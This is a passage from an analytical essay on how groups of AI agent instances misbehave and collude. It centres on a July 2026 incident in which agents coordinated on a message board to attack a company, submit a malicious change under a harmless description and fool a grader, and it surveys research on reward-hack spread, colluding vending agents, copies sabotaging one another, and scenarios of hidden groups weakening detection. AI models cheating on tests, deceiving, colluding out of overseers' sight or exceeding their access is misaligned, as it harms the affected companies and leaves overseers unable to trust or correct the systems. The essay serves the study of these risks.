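Wijk and colleagues judged that the group reached several results that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. But they ran no comparison, and they found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July the group still hadn't found the general method of fooling the grader it was looking for.

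### Evidence that AI had to read

Most of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues gave much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that the researchers didn't catch for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless description, and a reviewing agent suggested that this was less worrying because other agents on the board had approved it.

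Wijk and colleagues warn that this habit may have made the group look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. They also couldn't rule out deliberate deception, since GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident.

The basic facts are better supported. Wijk and colleagues traced 99 of 100 randomly chosen messages to an agent in their transcripts, and they estimate that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, so the counts of messages and participants are probably about right. The explanations of why a particular agent did something are less certain, as are the labels in the table of motives. No comparable outside investigation has covered the period after 13 July, although some of the best evidence of succession comes from that period.

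### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI attributes the incident to four habits of its models. They cheated to earn higher scores, rarely gave up on impossible tasks, communicated through unapproved channels, and adopted one another's goals too readily.

OpenAI thinks the communication grew out of training in which agents worked together on one task using an official messaging tool. Agents without the tool sometimes left notes on shared systems, perhaps as reminders to themselves. Other agents found the notes and realised they were not alone. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the more serious kinds, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

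If this is right, the models in the July group had already learned teamwork before they organised themselves. But OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate on a shared task when it gave them a way to cooperate, while the July agents had separate tasks and had to find a way themselves. Companies want models that work well in teams, so this kind of spillover from training may be hard to avoid.

In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and software that accompany its public products. The experiments are preliminary and OpenAI's own, but they suggest that the July behaviour depended partly on the model's instructions and software. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises the company for treating the whole problem as mostly prosaic and for including almost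 none of the agents' own reasoning in its technical report.

### What observers made of it

Cotra, giving her own view and not her employer's, was much more alarmed. In a passage that Dwarkesh Patel quotes, she said the incident felt more than halfway from the cases of AI cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She pointed to changes in the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition and length of their projects, and their willingness to deceive.

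She feared that the next step would be a group that secretly kept itself running inside an AI company. It could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it, while the company handed more of its work to AI. She thought agents would probably be able to set up such an operation within about six months. She noted that the July agents had not tried very hard to hide from people, because they were mostly concerned with an automated grader.

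Much of this depends on whether newer models would take up an older group's aims. The closest evidence, from 19 July, shows only that a newer model took up an older group's tools. But agents in July adopted goals from strangers on the board, sometimes against their own first judgment, so Cotra's next step isn't far-fetched.

The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, thought the alarm was mostly misplaced. He described an agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for its next step and then carries it out. At first he explained the "swarm" as the usual technique of having one such program start others to handle parts of its job. In a correction on 1 September, he acknowledged that OpenAI had run many hundreds of independent programs. He still found it "unexpected and cool" that unrelated programs had begun leaving one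 another messages.

His stronger objection is that the agents' written reasoning may not show why they acted as they did. Studies have found that models sometimes give plausible reasons that have little to do with how they reached an answer, and a model trained on science fiction may write like a character in it. So the excited remarks about finding "other agents" are poor evidence of what, if anything, was going on inside the models. But the objection doesn't apply to what the agents did, and their reasoning explains at least one of their actions well. They kept working for days after they had a correct flag, which makes little sense unless they expected a grader to reject it.

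Newport also compared a long run of this kind to a game of telephone that garbles the original goal. The comparison fits the agents' drift from solving a hacking exercise to attacking a company, but it fits less well with how steadily hundreds of them then worked on the grader problem, which didn't exist.

Venkatesh Rao's newsletter Contraptions takes a position between the two camps, arguing that the agents clearly planned for themselves and, to a fair degree, organised themselves, but that nobody has shown them inventing an independent final goal. On this view, commentators go wrong when they see a real resemblance to a familiar story and assume the rest of the story also applies. An agent that uses the last of its budget on an experiment for others resembles a soldier who sacrifices himself, but the resemblance doesn't show that the agent is loyal or brave. The neuroscientist Anil Seth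 made a similar complaint about Patel's essay.

Contraptions also discusses criticism from Heidy Khlaaf, a security engineer, who argued that the agents' success reflects OpenAI's weak defences as much as the agents' ability, and that words like "rogue" obscure this. Rao replies that ordinary security failures can explain how the agents got out, but not why they organised.

He proposes that researchers test this by fixing the security flaws, giving many agents hard, separate tasks and a safe place to leave messages, and seeing whether the same kind of organisation appears. They could then remove the lasting record but let agents talk while they are running, or keep the record and stop the agents from talking. The second comparison matters more for short-lived agents, because it would show how much of July's organisation depended on agents running at the same time.

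## Does the group need shared misaligned preferences?

Most of the July agents seem to have joined the attack to help themselves pass a test, yet together they did something that no operator wanted and no single agent had planned. So a group can misbehave on a large scale without a shared misaligned preference, meaning an unwanted goal that many instances hold and that each wants achieved, whichever instance achieves it. It is less clear whether a group could pursue something for years without one. If a dangerous group needs such a preference, developers have a good chance of finding it by testing one instance at a time. Otherwise, a group could be dangerous even if every instance passed its tests.

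There are at least five ways in which instances might end up working towards an outcome that their operators would reject.

| What the group is like | Who holds the unwanted goal | Why the other instances contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Instances share a long-term goal | All of them | Any instance's success counts as success for each |
| Instances care only about their own tasks | None, or a rare exception | Each expects to get something for itself |
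| Instances defer to their peers | Whichever instance others follow, or none | Training rewarded going along with others |
| Workers see only harmless pieces | A person or the orchestrator | Each piece looks like ordinary work |
| Every member behaves acceptably alone | Nobody | Each does its own job |

### When every instance wants the same thing

Suppose training makes a model want a certain company to dominate its market in thirty years, and its instances don't care which of them achieves this. Even without being offered a reward, an instance that will end in an hour has a reason to write an honest handover note, cover up for another instance, or take a risk that ends its own run early. Its successors start with the same goal in their weights, so the goal would survive even if someone deleted the shared record, and a successor could notice when a summary had distorted the goal.

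In *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research calls such an AI a "classic schemer" if its goal is so ambitious that achieving it requires control of the world's resources. Researchers who design safeguards often assume they face a classic schemer, because a safeguard that holds against a united opponent should also hold against a divided one.

Copies of one model share a goal only if it is about something in the world that they would all count as success. Having the same training doesn't guarantee this. If a model wants its own answer to score well, two copies of it have the same kind of desire, but they are rivals whenever only one can win, like equally ambitious twins applying for the same job.

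None of the groups described so far clearly had shared misaligned preferences. The compiler and theorem teams got their goals from people, and the July agents each had a separate test to pass. This is weak reassurance, because an AI with a long-term goal would have reason to hide it. But most of the misbehaviour that developers now see does not look like the pursuit of such a goal.

### Instances that care only about their own tasks

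Current AIs often cheat to score well, for example by writing code that passes only the known tests or by playing down problems with their work. Mallen calls the motivation behind this fitness-seeking, which means caring about scoring well, being reinforced or being deployed, rather than about a long-term outcome in the world. The simplest fitness-seeker wants only a high score on its present task.

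Such instances conspire poorly, because one that sees another tampering with a test will report it if doing so would raise its own score. Mallen therefore thinks that a copy of a model could be quite a good monitor of that model. A schemer would let another schemer's sabotage through, but a monitor that wants only a high score would risk that score by doing so and gain nothing. A fitness-seeker also has little use for a takeover that would take longer than its task. It can't wait for a better moment to misbehave, so developers will probably see early signs of trouble.

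Even recruiting helpers is difficult. An instance might start an unmonitored copy of itself, but the copy would expect nobody to score what it does, so it would have no obvious reason to help. Mallen thinks the copy might help anyway, out of something like habit.

He still expects sufficiently capable fitness-seekers to find ways to cooperate. For example, if one instance in many has larger ambitions, it can promise the others high scores in return for their help. The promise is believable as long as the group looks likely to win, because whoever controls the computers can give out high scores using almost no resources.

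The promise is more tempting to an instance that can get less without it. If honest work gives an instance a 90% chance of full marks, and full marks are all it cares about, it gains nothing by joining a plot with a 20% chance of success. But if its task is impossible, even a 1% chance is an improvement. Selfish instances should therefore be easiest to recruit when they are stuck, as most of the July agents on the message board were.

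Instances may also share interests without sharing a goal. If a model wants developers to keep using it, each copy has a reason to hide the others' misconduct, because a scandal could lead the company to withdraw them all. Training can also widen what each instance treats as its own task. A company might train instances during real work and score each action by its contribution to the whole operation's success. The instances might then treat the entire operation as one task, and their selfishness would no longer divide them. Mallen points out that companies could reduce this risk by giving instances many small tasks, though the instances would then work together less well.

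Mallen also expects the temptation to take control to grow as the instances become more capable. Once a group could easily take control, doing so might be a more reliable way to secure good scores than trusting people to keep awarding them. Mallen calls his analysis speculative, and nobody has tested this part of it. But his argument shows why selfishness protects better against weak instances than against very capable ones. Fitness-seekers might also pick up longer-term goals from one another while they work.

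### Selfish members of a lasting organisation

Selfish members can cooperate even if none of them has larger ambitions. *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (Cremer, 1986) showed that people with finite careers will cooperate more in an organisation that never ends than a model of a single encounter predicts.

An organisation has ten members. Each stays for ten periods, and in every period the longest-serving member leaves and a newcomer replaces it. A member who works gives up 1 and produces 3, which all ten share equally. It gets back only 0.3, so it would lose 0.7 by working if nothing else depended on its choice. But if all ten work, each gains 2, compared with nothing if nobody works.

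Now suppose the members follow a rule. Everyone works except the member in its final period, and if anyone else shirks, nobody ever works again. Nine members then produce 27 in each period, and everyone's share is 2.7. A member with two periods left compares these outcomes:

| Choice now | This period | Final period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.7 − 1 = 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Shirk | 2.4 | 0 | 2.4 |

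If the member shirks, only eight work, so the shares fall to 2.4, and in the next period there is nothing to share. The member therefore gets more by working, and the difference is larger for younger members, who have more to lose. The oldest member shirks because no later punishment can reach it, but the rule allows for that. Similarly, Cremer found that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks, because they work for a reward that comes later in their careers.

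Cooperation fails if all ten members leave together. Members have nothing to lose by shirking in the last period, so nobody works. They then have nothing to lose by shirking in the second-to-last period either, and the same argument applies to every earlier period. Partly staggered departures can be enough to sustain cooperation. If seven of the ten leave at once, a departing member still does slightly better by working in its second-to-last period, with a payoff of 2.9 against 2.7 for shirking. If eight leave at once, it does better by shirking.

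In *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, Kandori (1992) proved more generally that members with finite lives can sustain roughly any outcome that benefits them all, if their lives and periods of overlap are long enough. In his construction, members who punish a cheat are rewarded after the cheat has left, so it is in their interest to punish.

AI instances could meet some of these conditions, since operators often start them at different times and the group can continue indefinitely. But an instance that ends after answering one request can't be rewarded later. Newcomers also have to find out which members cheated before they arrived. *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) studies organisations whose new members remember nothing from before they joined, as is normal for an instance. Instances would have to rely on a shared record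 that a cheat can't easily alter.

The July agents don't fit this model well. It predicts that members near their end will contribute least, but several agents near the end of their budgets took risks for the others. More importantly for long-term goals, members in the example receive a share in every period. If a project produces no benefits for five years, selfish members who each last a week would have no reason to work on it.

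### Following peers

An instance may also help because others are doing something. One of the July agents reasoned that it should continue the attack because of "peers doing it". Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, reports that OpenAI traces some of this deference to training instances to work under an orchestrator. An instance scores well in this training by accepting assignments, and it may keep accepting them from a stranger on a message board.

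Deference lets misbehaviour spread even when the model has no steady goal. Anderson argues that when one instance starts to misbehave, others in the same situation are likely to follow. Developers could then test a model thoroughly, find no goal that it pursues across tasks, and still face a large group of instances that turns against them. He concludes that a safety argument based only on the absence of such goals would fail, and recommends that companies use a different model as the monitor, ideally one from another family.

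The July evidence for this is mixed, as Anderson acknowledges. An agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents who followed their peers may have needed little persuading. Anthropic's models have coordinated without permission too. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Claude Mythos 5, in separate runs of a security test, had coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other instances created. One had also attempted a real attack by pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. Anderson guesses that Anthropic trains its helpers in a similar way. He would worry less if helper training explained most of the behaviour than if models had learned from many kinds of training that going along with peers is rewarded.

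Deference makes many instances willing to join in, but it doesn't give the group a goal. Instances that follow whoever posted last will follow a call to stop as readily as a call to attack. A deferential group could pursue a goal for years only if its members kept receiving that goal from some source, such as a persistent coordinator or a plan they treated as an order.

### Harmless pieces of a harmful plan

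A person with a harmful goal is one such source. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* disclosed that a hacking group had used Claude to attack organisations around the world. *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, reports that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state and aimed at about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work without human involvement. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a security firm testing its clients' defences.

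They also divided the work. According to Anderson, some Claude instances split the campaign into tasks that looked innocent, and others carried them out. Checking whether a server accepts a certain password, or sorting accounts by access level, is routine work for a security tester. Anthropic's monitoring failed to stop tasks split up this way. Anderson says that, as far as he knows, every current monitoring method examines one agent's work at a time, and he cites research showing that this fails when an attacker spreads a harmful task across several agents.

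Small tasks therefore make it harder for selfish instances to gain anything by conspiring, but easier for someone else to use honest instances without their knowledge.

An AI orchestrator with a bad goal could use workers as the hackers did. If orchestrators were short-lived, each would have to pass the goal to its successor, so handover and drift would still be problems, but only for the orchestrators. Thousands of workers could come and go without learning the group's purpose. The group would be most vulnerable to a worker recognising that purpose and telling someone outside. A worker that only refused would achieve little, since the orchestrator could give the same task to another instance.

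### Acceptable members and bad results

It's possible that nobody in the group has a bad goal. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of instances with single instances of the same model on 12 tasks in which the most profitable course was harmful. The main tests used Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model from 2025.

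In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy of AI agents had to write a business plan. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US agencies had penalised companies. The agents had roles such as research director, cost analyst or web-search intern, and communicated by email. In the other two tasks, a project manager and several programmers had to write software. One program recommended news articles from a collection in which false stories attracted more readers. The other decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

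On average, the teams did better on the business goal and worse on ethics in both settings. In a blog post on the study, Shen and colleagues describe a bank that wanted more profit from consumer loans. A single instance declined to target the most profitable customers because it judged this predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. It scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans that would refinance automatically, with a plan to keep regulators from looking too closely. It scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

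An AI judge gave the consultancy scores, using ethical criteria adapted from the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. The judge may simply have preferred cautious language. However, Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if someone carried them out, and these raters also found the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72. Single instances refused more often, which explains part of the difference, but 2.27 of the original 2.92 points on a seven-point scale remained after the researchers removed every refusal.

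There are two likely causes in the records. First, agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, didn't consider ethics because nobody had made it part of their job, whereas a single instance with the whole problem in view almost always discussed it. Second, agents ignored objections. Those who raised concerns by email got no reply, and their colleagues later left them out of the conversation. In one run of the news task, an agent proposed a method that would spread as much misinformation as possible. The agent who had to approve it had written a more balanced method, but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict.

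The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Opus 4.5, the teams' ethics penalty in the consultancy fell from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. It almost disappeared in the hospital task but stayed at 0.14 in the news task. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a team. Changing the size or structure of the consultancy made little difference. So better training of individual instances can fix much of the problem, but developers have to test the teams to learn which tasks it has fixed.

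The researchers gave these teams a business goal, and the teams did not keep to a limit that single instances respected. The teams didn't develop a goal of their own, and none of the tasks lasted long. But a firm that let such teams run for years could pursue an ordinary goal by increasingly harmful means, and the team members most likely to object would have the least influence.

### When agents that would each wait refuse to wait together

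An agent is corrigible if it lets people oversee it, correct it and switch it off. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) showed mathematically that agents that are each corrigible alone may not be corrigible as a group.

They start from a simple game. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person who will either approve the action or stop it. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than acting. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the agent waits only when it is unsure enough of its own judgment. Say it expects its action to be worth μ, with variance σ², and β measures how erratic the person is. With normally distributed uncertainty, it waits if

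|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

In the example, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, they split the budget, and the firm earns 0.4 times what the first would have earned alone plus 0.6 times what the second would have earned alone. Both agents want only the firm's profit, but each expects its own campaign to earn 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. With a variance of 1 and β at 1, the limit in the formula is 0.5, so either agent would wait if the other campaign were off. It would expect 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching.

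If both agents plan to wait, the first expects a profit of 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from launching at once. It launches because the manager might otherwise run only the other campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second now expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from launching, so it launches too, and neither can gain by switching back alone. Their expected profits are then −0.10 and 0.10, although each would have expected about 0.4 if both had waited.

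The result doesn't depend on 0.48 being so close to the limit of 0.5. By the same formula, once one agent has launched, the other will prefer to launch whenever each agent's optimism about its own campaign, and pessimism about the other's, exceeds 0.3. Agrawal and colleagues proved that the problem disappears if the value of two actions together equals the sum of their separate values, because the other agent's action then doesn't affect the choice. They found that the problem reappears under many other ways of combining the two values.

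In this model the agents decide simultaneously, can't talk and never revise their beliefs. Real instances could agree either to wait or not to wait. The model is still a useful warning, because its agents' only flaw is overconfidence in their own work, which is common among AI agents and people. They have no wish to escape control and no unwanted goal.

### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

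*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, goes furthest with the idea that a group can produce a bad outcome without having a bad member. A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going in the same direction whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. Different people lead at different times, but the group still arrives.

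Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies adopt AI managers because companies without them fall behind. The automated companies trade mostly with one another, and ever faster, until their boards can no longer follow what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to survive. The ending is the same in a version where engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another where the banks automate as well. Critch describes competitive pressure as the control loop that keeps the process on course. Repairing or shutting down one company's AI wouldn't stop the process, because competitors would take over the work.

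Paul Christiano, who had argued that training on short tasks could produce long-term goals, asked which decision in this story goes wrong. He argued that if each AI manager served its shareholders, the company would invest heavily and grow fast, but the shareholders would still own the proceeds and could spend them on food and clean air. An AI manager that saw disaster coming would tell its board. In his view, competition explains why companies produce a lot, but not why the products stop going to people. He also thought that looking after human interests would barely reduce a company's efficiency, even in the long run. Vanessa Kosoy likewise thought that the AIs in the story were simply misaligned with their owners.

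Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees. A board that wants to keep up with competitors tells its AI manager to check in less often. The AI warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, and the board accepts this. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none can arrange it. Small losses of alignment can then compound. Critch noted that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ruthless competitors could gain a decisive lead early on.

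That calculation, like the simple arithmetic of compounding errors, assumes that nobody repairs a loss. But shareholders who notice that they are getting less can complain, sue or replace the manager. Christiano's objection therefore seems strong as long as people can still see what the companies do and change it. It becomes weaker if people have given up those powers to keep pace, which is the step Critch fears most. Christiano and Critch disagree about whether well-aligned AIs and their owners would agree on limits in time.

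This kind of process can last for decades even if no member plans beyond the next quarter. But it can only move towards what competition rewards, such as output or growth, so nobody could use it to pursue an arbitrary goal without first changing those rewards.

### Whether diverse AIs would collude

The engineer K. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could safely get reliable answers from even very capable untrusted AI systems by having them compete with and check one another. He replied to the many researchers who assumed such systems would inevitably collude that collusion depends on conditions designers control.

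Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) restates the conditions that make collusion easier or harder. Collusion is harder among many systems with different histories and opposed tasks than among a few similar ones. It is also harder when the systems have limited communication, make one-off decisions and cannot watch what the others do, and especially when a single defector can ruin the plot. Drexler would have some AIs propose plans and others criticise them, while people choose among the plans and further AIs carry out each step and report on the work. Companies would want much of this anyway, since independent critics also catch honest mistakes.

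Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, gave the standard reply. If twenty systems far smarter than people could all do better by cooperating, it is rash to assume they won't find a way, including one that no human has thought of. They wouldn't need similar goals. Two systems with completely different goals could both prefer to remove the humans and divide what is left, unless one system's gain were exactly the other's loss. Drexler answered that to dismiss the whole approach, his critics would have to show that collusion is inevitable in every possible design, and this argument doesn't show that.

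Other participants in the discussion thought that the number of systems might weaken Drexler's argument. Dictators keep their inner circles small because a rebel can more easily gather enough supporters in a large one. Another participant accepted Drexler's argument for large, carefully designed groups but expected two very capable systems in an open-ended debate to collude.

Conspiracies are much safer among copies, because of the same similarity that makes votes among them nearly worthless. Suppose a plot fails if any member reports it, and each member has a 1% chance of doing so. With 10 independent members, the plot survives 90% of the time, with 100 members 37%, and with 1,000 members 0.004%. If all the members are copies that would make the same choice, it survives 99% of the time, however many there are.

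Companies often build a whole system on one model, including the part that checks the rest. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an operator can't easily tell when agents built on the same model fail together, because a shared failure looks like agreement. The July agents had most of the conditions that Drexler lists as favouring collusion. Nearly all the agents in the attack ran the same model, they could talk freely, and the few that refused to join couldn't stop the rest. So the incident supports his list of conditions but doesn't test his remedy.

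King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes theoretical work that makes a similar recommendation, arguing that perfect alignment is impossible and that varied AI systems could correct one another. Drexler's case seems right for systems of roughly today's ability, if operators vary the models and restrict their communication. It is hard to know which conditions would still hold for much more capable systems.

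### Which long-term goals need a shared preference

A group can pursue a long-term goal without a shared preference if something keeps supplying the goal or rewarding progress towards it. A person can do this, as the hackers did for Claude, and so can an orchestrator, a written plan that members treat as an order, or competition between firms. The members can be selfish, deferential or unaware of what they are part of. Most of what companies now want from AI teams can be done this way, and so can some very harmful projects, including any that reward their members regularly.

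Shared misaligned preferences matter most when operators would stop the group if they knew its goal, and when pursuing that goal gives members nothing along the way. For example, a group might spend five years trying to weaken the oversight of a company's AI systems so that it can eventually do as it likes. An instance that ends this afternoon will never benefit, and it might earn a better score by reporting the plan. It needs a motive to keep quiet and do the work, and the most dependable one is a preference for the outcome itself. Promises of later reward might be enough for some instances, but the promises would have to come from a credible source, which would itself need a long-term goal.

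Perhaps only a small part of the group has to share the misaligned preference. The instances that matter most are those that write the plan, revise it when circumstances change and decide what to hide. The others can do work that looks ordinary. If one instance in a hundred starts out with the goal, a group that starts 1,000 instances a week gains about ten that have it every week, although they would have to find one another and get into positions to steer the rest. Tests on a few dozen instances could easily miss the ones with the goal.

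A group whose members didn't want any particular long-term outcome could still gain a great deal of power by pursuing something measurable, such as revenue or the number of copies running, as long as somebody rewarded them for it. If the rewards stopped or were given for something else, the members would have no reason to carry on, whereas instances that wanted the outcome itself would look for another way to reach it.

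## What breaks such a group apart

Suppose a few instances hold an unwanted goal and begin to recruit others. For the goal to last for years, the group has to survive quarrels among its members, objections, reports to people, the loss of the machines it runs on, and messages from impostors. Researchers have seen some version of each among AI agents, though mostly in experiments that lasted hours.

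### Quarrels between copies

Anthropic tested what copies of one model do when their instructions conflict. Three instances of the same Claude model had to rewrite a Python program that was running on a shared machine. Each had a different target language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic let them work for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each of several models.

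Only one language could win, and with every model, the instances soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and carried out sabotage that seemed to come from someone else. Some runs ended when one instance locked the others out, some ended when all but one gave up, and some never reached a settlement.

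The instances shared the same weights and differed by little more than one word in their instructions, yet this didn't make them allies. A long-lived group could split in the same way without any operator causing it, if successive summaries changed the goal differently in two branches. The branches would then undo each other's work.

Newer models were better at making peace. In 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5, all three instances agreed to a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or did not end. Instances that made peace often realised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Many apologised, removed their sabotage and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, the instances held a contest to see which version of the program performed best. In one, the instance working in Rust looked for measurements that would seem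 neutral but probably favour Rust. The losers accepted the result and dropped the languages their users had asked for.

More capable models might be better at holding a divided group together, though perhaps under the goal of whichever member negotiates best. But Mythos-class instances often locked the others out before making peace, and more capable models can use force faster. Instances that valued a goal for its own sake, and not just because a user requested it, might also be less willing to give it up.

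### Broken deals

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, models compete openly. Each runs its own vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to earn the most money. The models can email one another under human names.

In a run from July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 all bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. A Ukrainian account, Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, describes what happened next. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but said it wouldn't report it, because undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the $2.14 price, Sol asked the simulated management to punish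 Opus for breaking the deal. Management answered every complaint by saying it might or might not act, and it never did.

The deal was fragile because a machine could profit by undercutting the others. Suppose the three machines sell 300 bottles a day between them and customers always choose the cheapest. At $2.15, each machine sells 100 bottles and earns $65 a day. A machine that charges $2.14 sells all 300 and earns $192. Once the others match its price, each earns $64. Cheating brings in an extra $127 on the first day and costs only $1 a day afterwards. The others could have wiped out that gain by selling at cost for two days.

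These models were rivals for one prize, so their broken promises are weak evidence about instances that share a goal. Copies of one model may also cooperate more easily. In a pricing game that Anthropic ran with three to eight agents, those with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents with no direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list. But copies can also abandon cooperation together. When Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do badly if everyone does it, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at once.

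Whether models make and break such deals seems to depend more on training than on ability. Futurism reports that an earlier Claude model formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Anthropic attributed this kind of conduct to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. According to Anderson, it disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of Opus 4.8. But TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke agreements with its rivals. In September, three newer models didn't collude at all, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), although all three deceived their suppliers.

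### Members who object

Members can also reject what the rest of the group is doing. In *Import AI 472*, Clark describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro 71 mathematics problems. The agents had a message board, private messages and a library that published every successful proof. Their instructions forbade cheating. They had solved 37 problems after 57 minutes, when one agent found a way to trick the program that checked the proofs. Others copied the trick from the library, and within 27 minutes the agents had "solved" the remaining 34.

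Nine agents used the trick freely, and five more joined them after hesitating. Some hesitant agents saw the checker accept false proofs and decided the ban was a bluff. Others gave up on honest work because cheating agents kept finishing the problems first.

Twenty-four agents refused and protested. One filed bug reports demanding disqualifications and wrote in its research journal that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers restored the integrity of the event. Another called the event a sham on the public board. Several proposed repairs to the checker. The other 62 agents never noticed the cheating.

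Of the 38 agents that knew about the scheme, 24 objected and 14 cheated. The objectors failed to stop it because they couldn't remove a false proof or penalise a cheat, and nobody was monitoring the private channel for complaints. They would have succeeded if the scheme had needed most of the informed agents to cooperate, but each agent could cheat without help. A long project that depends on many specialists would be easier to disrupt by refusing to take part.

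The timing of an objection matters too. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass, and told them to report the problem instead of cheating. In many of the experiments, agents could see a teammate's cheat. After one warning in the team chat, 20% of them cheated, but 82% did so after the same warning if the shared record showed that the system had accepted the cheat. When the record didn't show this and one cheat was visible, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

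An early objection may stop a bad idea from spreading, but a single objector will probably lose once the idea has visibly worked. Vaid thinks this partly explains why DeepMind's objectors failed, since the checker had already accepted the cheats. A group with a distant goal has few successes to show in its first years, so it might remain open to objections for longer.

More capable models don't reliably object more often. After seeing one accepted cheat, 58% of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated, compared with 96% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents and 86% of agents running the older GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may depend on the task. A model that resists its peers is a safeguard only if its own aims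 are good, because it would also be harder to talk out of a harmful goal.

### Members who tell a human

An objector who fails to persuade the group can still end its project by telling the right person. If N members each independently report with probability p, the chance that nobody reports is

P(no report) = (1 − p)^N

About 1,200 agents took part in the July 2026 message board, and none of them told a human. If each agent had a 0.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that none would was 0.995^1200, or about 0.2%.

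| Each agent's chance of telling a human | Chance that none of 1,200 does |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 89% |
| 0.1% | 30% |
| 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% |

If the agents acted independently, each one's chance of reporting was probably below about 0.25%. Counting only the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face raises this limit to about 0.43%.

These limits describe what the agents did in one situation. They may have been willing to act differently in another. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system search their roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human, and it found between three and six. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials wasn't its task. Others thought they had no way to contact anyone and didn't look for one. Some treated the message board as the authority to report to, and one posted a call for urgent containment there after seeing a private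 key in some logs. DeepMind's agents had an official complaints channel, and several used it. The models and the misconduct were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that agents are much more likely to report when they have an obvious way to do so.

Anderson suggests another reason for the silence. Agents mostly found the board while looking for a way to cheat, so those most likely to report may never have seen anything to report. In that case, the 0.25% limit wouldn't apply to the model in general.

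The assumption of independence is an even bigger problem, because about 95% of the agents in the attack ran the same model. Suppose their willingness to report depends on something they all share, such as whether the instructions name a person to contact, so that each instance has a 5% chance of reporting in one situation out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average chance is still 0.5%, but the chance that all 1,200 stay silent is now 90% instead of 0.2%. The silence in July is therefore consistent both with a model that never reports and with one whose instances would report in large numbers if one detail of the situation were different.

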